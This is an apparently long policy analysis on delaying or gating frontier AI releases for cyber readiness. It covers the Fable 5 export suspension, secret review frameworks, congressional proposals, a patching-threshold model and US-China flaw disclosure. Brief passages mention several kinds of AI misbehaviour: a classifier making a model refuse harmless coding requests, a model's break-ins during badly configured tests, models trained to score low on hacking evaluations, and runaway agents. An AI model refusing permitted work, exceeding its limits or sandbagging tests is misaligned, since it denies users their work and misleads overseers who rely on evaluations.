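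Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes this as an exchange for security commitments. These included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

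Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's own version of what it promised:

- Government partners get early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and joins the clearinghouse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint security research.
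- It works with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard.

It had also trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, which made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests.

None of these commitments measures whether government networks had become safer, which was the condition the official had given Axios. Either the agencies finished their work without announcing it, or officials accepted something other than that condition. The early-access promise doesn't specify a number of days. It applies before broad release, whereas the order's 30 days come before even the trusted partners get a model. Anthropic could therefore let partners start patching while the government tests.

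### Stopping a release and scheduling one

The June episode shows that the American government can stop a release quickly without passing a licensing law, holding a hearing or publishing a standard. Commerce could have sent the same letter before 9 June, since officials knew the release was coming. In that narrow sense, the government can already delay a release as well as interrupt one.

However, no rule determined when the delay would end. Officials lifted the controls when the negotiations succeeded, so a water company or browser maker that wanted to patch its systems during the suspension could not have known whether it had a week or six months.

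The power is also narrower than the shutdown suggested. Lutnick's order applied to foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks. A developer with these checks could keep selling to Americans under a similar order. That would keep its revenue up but do little for hardening, because a criminal could still use an American's account.

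An order to one developer also delays only that developer. Commerce could send letters to every American laboratory with a comparable model, but the letters would not cover Chinese developers of open-weight models.

The strongest argument that June gave Washington some control over release timing is that any developer that officials now privately ask to wait knows what happened to the one that reportedly refused. "Voluntary" review may therefore have more force than the June order gives it, and a company might postpone a launch by a few weeks without the public learning why. It's hard to tell how often this happens. There is no public sign of a comparable order in September, when OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating.

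Using the threat again would also have drawbacks for the government. The suspension cut off American businesses, allied governments and security teams, and prompted the security leaders' letter of protest. It also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid depending on American models, when Trump's 2025 export order was meant to encourage that dependence. A developer with less to lose than Anthropic might also challenge such a suspension in court, where its legal basis is untested because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

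Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would give developers notice and a standard to meet, but it would help other defenders plan only if it also set dates.

### The framework that nobody could read

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to write the voluntary framework for reviewing models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House said they finished on time and invited companies to a meeting the following Tuesday, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. The Croatian site tportal, citing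 Axios, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, so they may have known roughly what to expect.

The administration planned to share the criteria for covered models only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official explained in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed list of hacking tests would reveal to attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train models to score low on those tests.

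But the rest of the framework could be public without giving that away. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its publication in September, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan a launch around it and may learn late that it should have allowed another month. Secrecy therefore favors the established companies, although Sacks had wanted a voluntary scheme partly to keep them from capturing the regulator.

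The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the scheme has helped anyone patch software, because outsiders don't know which models the government has seen, for how long, or whether the clearinghouse reported any flaws to software makers as a result.

### The Accord and the new name

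On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control: technical controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The government does not appoint the auditors or tell them how to test.

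The Accord is voluntary and contains no rule about release dates. Companies promise to fix the problems that auditors find, but not to delay a model's release until they have. The Accord covers the behaviour of the companies' own models, so it would not give a hospital time to patch its systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a sentence that raises the possibility of binding rules: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

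*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the Accord with the voluntary pledges Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Sanger notes that the Accord goes further by putting outside experts inside the companies, where they can report what they see. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told him that the people who drafted them already knew voluntary promises would not be enough, which is why Biden's order followed. Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies.

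On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The Commerce Department's testing unit now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Marine Corps told its staff that the new term covers the same technologies and leaves security and purchasing rules unchanged.

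CAISI's staffing may affect release timing more than its name does, because any rule that makes a release depend on tests needs people to run them. Sanger calls the unit a "bit player" beside its far larger British counterpart. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. His order of 2 June also opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", yet the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models ten days after he signed it. The vow suggests that Trump is unlikely to sign a licensing law, but it is a poor guide to whether his officials would intervene again when a particular model alarms them.

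### A Democratic Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, with 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate by WilmerHale's count. The new Congress meets in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though he doesn't believe AI decided many votes.

Members of the new Democratic majority have proposed several ways to regulate AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development on the party's first-day agenda, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, favours an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called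 for enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Other proposals would require certified readiness against cyber attacks before a release.

Passing any of them will be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least five Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats would be 12 votes short in the Senate and 34 short in the House. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) adds that the party is divided over licensing and that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Bipartisan bills have better odds, as do measures attached to spending or defence bills.

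Some Republicans may also resist rules that keep tools from defenders. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who wants AI security to be a bipartisan priority, told MeriTalk that defenders must be able to use advanced AI to find and fix flaws before adversaries exploit them. By that reasoning, he could more easily accept a hold that gives defenders early access than one like June's, which took the model away from them too.

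Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, their committees could also demand the unpublished framework, the evidence behind the June directive and a record of which models the government has reviewed, although the White House could contest these demands.

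## Proposals to make release depend on certified cyber readiness

If Congress writes a rule on release dates, it will have to decide what inspectors must certify before a model goes on sale. They could certify that the model's safeguards would stop customers from using it in attacks, or that the operators of likely targets, such as hospital networks and water plants, have fixed the flaws such a model can exploit.

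Good safeguards on a model protect an unpatched hospital only from people who use that developer's service, while an installed patch also helps against attackers who use stolen, foreign or open-weight models. Almost every published proposal would certify the model rather than whether defenders have installed patches.

The lack of a written standard may already be affecting releases. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." Outsiders can't easily check this claim because the government's testing framework is secret.

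### Certifying the model

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves American aircraft. Frontier models would undergo tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. A government agency or private firms authorised by the government could run the tests. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

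Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, describes when an agency could act. Under one option, the agency could not rely on its own judgement of the risk and would have to find that a developer had skipped a required report, that the outside evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or that an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards working. It could then fine the developer, forbid new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale.

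Amodei's November plan would block models above certain capability thresholds, which an agency such as CAISSI would set. He suggested no values for them, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site.

The draft bill Anthropic took to Congress in October was narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block it. A model that finds flaws in thousands of products could cause that much damage, but the department would struggle to prove the damage was imminent while the model's safeguards were working.

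Other laws and bills also concentrate on developers and their models.

| Law or bill | What it checks | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, a 2025 bill | Private bodies approved by the state certify models | Certification is voluntary and strengthens a developer's defence in lawsuits |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Amodei describes it as a transparency law, under which developers disclose safety procedures and tests | Disclosure, not approval |
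| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce "systemic" risks | No approval beforehand, but the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill | Licensed private organisations audit developers | The commerce secretary can suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a release gate, according to the summary in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) points out that the act never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. Sexton, who advises the think tank Third Way, wants mandatory vetting, early access for trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, and time limits on any decision to block. He also thinks CAISI's $15 million budget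 is too small for systematic testing and asks for at least $100 million.

More modest schemes may be easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while those that match what companies already do have become law. OpenAI's proposal includes an evaluator that cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

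A regulator could also certify a model in stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes stronger safeguards for any model that can complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, at a rate distinguishable from zero. It calls this a minimum tripwire, "not a standalone release rule".

Model certification could account for readiness indirectly. The harm a model can do depends partly on how secure the systems it attacks are, so a thorough assessment under Anthropic's framework or the EU Act would estimate how many hospitals remain exposed. Neither makes release depend on that estimate. ARI identifies a further limit. Safety cases, which are developers' written arguments that a model is safe enough, can improve decisions that a developer controls, but they can't stop a dangerous ability from spreading through other people's research.

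### What aircraft and drug approval certify

The FAA approves an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, and can ground the aircraft later. For Boeing's 737 MAX, it left much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Certification depends on the independence of the people doing it, so Anthropic's framework suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

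Aviation regulators also certify readiness. American airports that handle scheduled airline flights generally need a certificate, which requires rescue and firefighting equipment suited to the size of the aircraft they serve. An unprepared airport loses the flights, but the aircraft can still fly elsewhere. AI regulators can't copy this because barring sales of a model to an unprepared hospital does not stop another customer from using it to attack that hospital.

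Drug approval shows how slow certification can be. Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and he wants reforms to speed it up. By most estimates, the lead over open-weight models would run out before an AI regulator finished even a one-year review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has review targets, usually ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one, but a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses its target.

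The FDA sometimes certifies hospitals as well. For several years it required hospitals giving CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment made from a patient's immune cells, to train staff and keep on site a drug for a dangerous side effect. It dropped the requirement in 2025, after doctors had gained experience. This is a useful precedent for ending a restriction once people have learned to manage a danger.

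David Sacks has said that Amodei wants a DMV for AI, meaning an agency like the state offices that register cars and license drivers. In the same dispute, reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. A readiness gate could do the same by covering only models with strong hacking ability.

### Proposals that certify defenders

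One published proposal, Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), clearly ties release to the state of defences, though there may be other, less prominent ones. The paper recommends tying early access for defenders to tested patches, protected assets, coverage of open-source components, and support for organisations that could not otherwise ship fixes. These recommendations are for a release review and set no numerical threshold.

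Several other proposals include only part of this idea. Landolt and colleagues would give defenders early access to a model for a set period, which would end whether or not anyone had patched. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists helping power companies to patch among its "societal readiness" measures. Anthropic's framework calls for binding patching schedules for critical operators, adjusted to what each sector can manage. It would also have the national cybersecurity agency handle 10 to 100 times the present number of flaw reports, each within seven days. The framework has rules for releasing models, but doesn't link them to patching.

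Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* reports that the European Central Bank asked eurozone banks for plans to deal with new AI models by 31 October. Andrew Bailey, who heads the Financial Stability Board, told G20 governments that the safe release of such models should be a priority. Neither step requires developers to delay release until banks are ready.

### How a readiness gate would work

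A regulator would first need a list of operators. Counting each operator equally would distort the measure of readiness, because the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Weighting operators by the number of people they serve would give a city's water company more weight than a village's.

The regulator would then need a measure, such as the share of operators that have patched every serious flaw on a set list. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the White House announced on 14 July, could supply that list. According to Commey, it has begun collecting and prioritising flaws found with AI, but its announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repairs them.

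Someone would also have to check the operators' claims. Auditors already check compliance with the electricity sector's patching rules. Water systems are harder to check. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of these systems, but withdrew the instruction after several states and industry groups sued.

Finally, the rule needs a threshold and a maximum delay. Suppose a model can go on general sale when 90% of listed operators have patched, or after 120 days, whichever comes first. The table gives invented results for 1,000 operators, weighted equally for simplicity.

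| Sector | Operators | Patched by day 60 | Patched by day 90 | Patched by day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 400 | 320 | 392 | 400 |
| Electricity | 300 | 150 | 285 | 297 |
| Hospitals | 200 | 60 | 160 | 190 |
| Water | 100 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 535 | 857 | 927 |

If patching continues steadily between day 90 and day 120, the total reaches 900 on day 109. The model then goes on sale even though only about a third of the water companies have patched. Because water companies make up a tenth of the list, the rule would allow release even if none of them had patched.

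A sector that makes up more than 10% of the list can delay release by itself. If its share of the list is *w* and everyone else has patched, the total reaches 90% only when the sector has patched at least 1 − 0.1/*w* of its own entries. That is half for hospitals (*w* = 0.2) and three quarters for banks (*w* = 0.4).

Requiring 90% in every sector would reveal the water companies' trouble but do little to fix it. It would delay the model's sale from day 109 to day 120, by which time 40 water companies would be patched instead of about 33. Treating a lagging sector as a signal to send engineers and isolate exposed machines would be more useful. The developer could also sell the model on time but keep its strictest cyber safeguards in place until that sector caught up.

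Because the rule allows release after 120 days or once readiness is certified, whichever comes first, readiness can only bring the release forward. At ordinary patching rates it would rarely do so. If operators patched like the machines in the earlier worked example, with fixes starting on day 90 and a half-life of 55 days, they would reach 90% on day 273. With a 90-day half-life, they would reach it on day 389. In both cases the model would be released on day 120, and the audit would not affect the date.

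The gate is therefore worth having only if it speeds up patching. It could do so by giving developers a reason to pay for repairs. If each day of delay costs a developer $10 million, releasing on day 109 instead of day 120 saves $110 million, some of which the developer could spend helping operators that are slow to patch.

Commey's model also suggests that speed matters more than a long window. Defenders deploy protection at a rate of *μ* per year, and sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute for the held model at a rate of *λ* per year. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers have a substitute and before a window of *τ* years closes is

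*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Commey's illustrative value for *λ* is 0.95, so attackers take about a year on average. If defenders average six months (*μ* = 2), a 120-day window gives them a 42% chance of finishing in time. Extending the window to a year raises the chance to 64%. Halving the defenders' average to three months instead, with the window still at 120 days, raises it to 65%.

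### Year 2000 reports and bank tests

The best precedent for measuring readiness across many organisations is the preparation for the Year 2000 problem. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. The White House budget office made federal agencies report their progress every quarter and set a deadline of 31 March 1999 for their most important systems. About nine in ten of those systems met it, which left nine months to repair the rest. The Energy Department asked the electricity industry's reliability council to track utilities in the same way. A 1998 law gave companies some protection from lawsuits over honest statements about their readiness, to encourage them to share what they knew.

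Few serious Year 2000 failures occurred, but people still dispute how much the repairs helped, since some countries that spent far less on them also had little trouble. Organizations knew the date and type of flaw in advance, and no attacker was looking for the systems they had missed. Year 2000 reporting is therefore good evidence that governments can collect readiness figures and publish them by sector, but weaker evidence that such figures would predict how well systems withstand attack.

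Banks undergo more demanding tests. Since 2014, the Bank of England has run CBEST, a scheme in which testers imitate real attackers against a bank's live systems. European Union rules that took effect in January 2025 require the most important financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years. In 2024 the European Central Bank also examined how 109 banks would recover from a successful cyber attack. Supervisors follow up on weaknesses with each bank. If model releases depended on the results, those weaknesses could also delay an AI developer that has no control over the bank's repairs.

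### Objections to a gate

If a rule required every operator to be ready, the slowest one would set the release date. The 90% threshold and the latest date prevent that, but they leave out the operators who are probably worst protected. Many of these operators are slow for good reasons. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, mentions equipment that must keep running and suppliers who reveal little about their products. Even banks take weeks or months to test patches and get managers' approval, according to Olson in *Anthropic’s ‘too dangerous to release’ Mythos AI model is a wake-up call*. A fair measure would count a machine as protected if the operator had isolated it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* suggests that private companies and Congress provide money and technical help for weak sectors such as municipal water.

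A gate could also give operators and rival developers a veto. A delay protects operators and does them little harm, so some might patch slowly on purpose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud services that would belong on any serious list, and Google also sells its own frontier models. The latest date limits this power. In the example, 28 of the 927 operators that would have patched by day 120 could keep the total below 900 by refusing, but they would delay the release by only 11 days. Lawmakers could further reduce the temptation to stall by penalizing missed patching deadlines regardless of any model's release.

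Gaming is a more serious problem, because the developer helps to determine the measure. Each flaw it reports adds a fix that operators must install, so a developer in a hurry could search less thoroughly. Operators could also leave old machines off their inventories. An outside body would therefore have to decide which fixes count, and freeze the list early enough for operators to finish. Auditors can scan internet-connected systems remotely, but would have to visit a random sample of operators to check the rest. These checks would detect crude cheating more easily than a developer's half-hearted search for flaws.

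Even an accurate score covers only known flaws, so a fully patched operator may still be vulnerable to the held model, as Firefox was to GPT-6 Cyber. As in the bank tests, regulators could let authorised testers use the held model to attack a sample of operators that had passed. If it took over most of their networks, the 90% figure would be weak evidence of readiness. Judging by AISI's runs, the computing would cost little, but supervising the tests safely would be expensive. Claude's break-ins during badly configured tests show what can go wrong.

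The hardest objection concerns foreign and open-weight developers. A law can reach foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU AI Act does, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Commey recommends reviewing a restriction when new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, people remove a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy promised protections. A restriction with these review conditions would at least not keep a model from defenders after attackers had an equivalent. But it would also let an outside developer end the restriction at any time by releasing new weights.

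The Mythos hold shows how this could happen. A 120-day gate starting on 7 April would have run until 5 August. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, nine days earlier, and only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have postponed their publication. The American regulator would then have had to decide whether Kimi K3 was comparable, and the model's mixed results on the British and American hacking tests would have made that difficult. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, which would keep it from many criminals but not from a state.

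## Whether the United States and China would coordinate timing or repairs

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no American rule could have stopped it. A delay that outlasts such releases needs some cooperation from China. The two governments could agree on release dates, or they could leave the dates alone and help each other fix the flaws that the models find, which would require much less of either. So far they have agreed only to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents.

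### How China answered the calls to slow down

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about Altman's and Musk's support for slowing down. Xinhua's *外交部回应马斯克等人涉华言论* (2026) quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as replying that "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition only disrupt global AI governance. The next day, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), he argued that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He also pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, which updates a list of AI risks and suggests ways to reduce them.

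The hostility had a lot to do with the rest of Amodei's plan. He wanted to ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smuggling, distillation and remote use of foreign data centres. He wrote that this could widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, the state-run *Global Times* called the argument for slowing down a "cold war script" aimed at China.

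Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lianhe Zaobao that the two sides agree that safety matters but disagree about who defines the safety rules. He thinks each of Amodei's measures has a legitimate security or intellectual-property case, but that they become competition policy if they are judged by whether they slow China down. He would start with limited risks that both countries want to avoid and that each can verify.

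The Fudan University commentary that tied Anthropic's June call for a pause to its share offering also doubts that a pause could work. It argues that a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, whereas missile silos are visible from outside, and that models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. The commentary adds that, a day after Anthropic's call, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sent six engineers to help the NSA use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. It also lists NATO among the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June, though Anthropic did not name the organisations that joined.

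That complaint is stronger against a cyber hold than against a pause in training. During the Mythos hold, American spies could reportedly use the model while Chinese companies could not use it to check their own code. Beijing has good reason to see such a hold as a head start for a rival, even if it helps protect American hospitals.

### Why Chinese firms publish weights

Keeping model weights private for a few months may hurt a Chinese developer more than a similar delay would hurt Anthropic. Chinese firms have fewer advanced chips, so they can serve fewer customers themselves, and many foreign companies don't want to send data to China. Publishing the weights lets customers run the model on their own machines. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage. The Chinese government encourages open-source AI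 in its AI+ Initiative. Still, Chinese developers don't always publish their weights, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed.

Since 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI to its public to pass a security assessment before release if the service could influence public opinion. The tests focus on forbidden and harmful content, and the rules apply more clearly to services than to downloadable weights. No published Chinese rule is known to delay a model because of its hacking ability. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was the company's own decision.

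Chinese companies and scientists have made voluntary promises that come closer. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments that included testing their models by attacking them. Earlier that year, leading Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyber attacks on its own. Neither document covers what a developer should do with a finished model that can carry out such attacks.

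China has its own reason to coordinate, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can use it to attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the model nearly matches Mythos at cyber exploits.

### What the two governments agreed in September

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The present dialogue began in New York in September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Trump and Xi then announced two agreements at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September.

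The United States and China agreed to continue their dialogue on artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use its preferred term. The different names matter little for patching, because both versions limit the dialogue to exchanging views on risks and benefits.

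The other agreement was to set up a channel for AI incidents. Before the summit, Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyber attacks by groups outside government, according to Arab48's Arabic report (2026). But neither government defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

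Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government still needs a domestic rule requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then need a common threshold for warning each other, and he suggests that an agent breaking into computers in either country could meet it. The channel would also need technical staff and some protection for sensitive information. Warnings through it could stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but they would come after something had gone wrong, so they would not help anyone patch beforehand.

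On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next round to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had agreed to meet on 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

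Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against its safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

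Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt discussions unrelated to them. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Whether they would agree on release dates

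A small delay by a Chinese developer would help defenders considerably. In the earlier example with a 90-day half-life, a four-month lead left 21% of machines patched. If the Chinese developer waited two extra weeks, as Z.ai did, the share would rise to 29%. A 30-day wait would raise it to 37%.

An agreement on publishing weights would also be easy to check, because everyone can see when weights are published. The Fudan researchers' objection about secret training does not apply. But neither government seems to want such an agreement. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyber attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each side expects the other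 to keep going, like the laboratories in the race game that release because they expect their rival to.

A bargain would need to offer China something it wants. Chips are the obvious candidate, but the Commerce Department tightened limits on remote access to them on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that China trails the United States by a small enough margin to believe it can catch up.

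In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the US-China AI dialogue next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That fits Bessent's agenda and would be a more realistic start than agreeing on common dates. If both countries ran similar hacking tests before release, each could at least recognise the other's most dangerous models, though they would still have to decide what to do about a bad result.

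### One flaw, three kinds of software

The United States and China would not need to agree on model release dates to repair software together. If an American laboratory's model found a flaw in software used in both countries, coordinated disclosure would have the laboratory verify the flaw and tell the code's maintainer. The two would agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the details. The maintainer would write a fix, and companies that build the code into their own products would prepare updates before the fix is released.

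Cooperation gets difficult during the embargo, when a flaw is kept secret until its fix comes out, because anyone who knows about the flaw could exploit it in the meantime. The difficulty depends on who maintains the software.

Open-source code is the easiest case because repairs can reach both countries without an agreement between their governments. When OpenAI reported flaws to the Linux maintainers, it also helped Chinese servers that run Linux. The maintainers can be anywhere, and outsiders can inspect the fix. Coordination is harder with companies that ship their own versions of Linux, including Huawei. Linux distributors have a private mailing list where flaws can be kept secret for up to 14 days while they prepare updates. China requires makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days, so a Chinese distributor that learned of a flaw before the announcement might have to tell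 the government.

The maintainers could reduce this risk by telling distributors later. Suppose a fix takes 14 days to write and distributors need three days to build it into their products. If the maintainers tell Chinese distributors on day 1, the Chinese government could know about the flaw for almost two weeks before a fix comes out. If they instead finish the fix first and tell all distributors two days before publishing it, the government's head start is at most two days, but distributors would finish a day after publication, leaving their customers exposed for that day. This seems a worthwhile tradeoff, and it treats American and Chinese distributors alike.

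Fixing a flaw in an American product such as Windows requires little from Beijing, because Microsoft writes the fix and sends it to Chinese customers as it does to everyone else. Cooperation matters mostly when Chinese researchers or models find the flaw. Chinese law allows researchers to report flaws to the product's maker, and Chinese researchers have long been among the most productive at finding them in Microsoft's products.

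Microsoft now gives Chinese companies less early warning of software flaws. It runs a programme that gives security firms details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so they can prepare protections. After attacks on its SharePoint software in July 2025, which it attributed partly to Chinese state hackers, it investigated whether the programme had leaked. It then stopped sending sample attack code to firms in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, including China. Those firms now get a written description when the patch is released, so users in China probably get protection slightly later.

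The hardest case is a flaw that an American finds in a Chinese vendor's product, such as a home router sold in Europe and America. The vendor has to write the fix, and it must report the flaw to the Chinese government. If the fix takes 30 days, Chinese officials could know about the flaw for four weeks while routers abroad are still open to attack. If the finder withholds the flaw from the vendor to prevent this, anyone else who finds it can still attack the routers, many of which belong to people outside China.

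The finder could shorten that period by sending the maker a tested patch with the report. If the maker then ships the update within a week, officials would know about the flaw for only a few days before a fix is available. Many routers would still remain vulnerable, because owners rarely update them and some models no longer get updates.

| Software | Who writes the fix | Who might learn too early | What helps most |
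|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | Maintainers in any country | Governments, through distributors | Telling all distributors just before release |
| American vendor's product | The vendor | Attackers, through early-warning programmes | Letting Chinese finders report directly |
| Chinese vendor's product | The vendor | The Chinese government, through the vendor | Sending a tested patch with the report |

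### What each side suspects the other of keeping

China's two-day rule comes from its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect in September 2021. Makers must report a flaw's technical features and the affected versions to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rule has some legitimate benefits, since the ministry can warn operators and press slow vendors to act. But it also gives a government with a large hacking programme early knowledge of flaws that have no fix.

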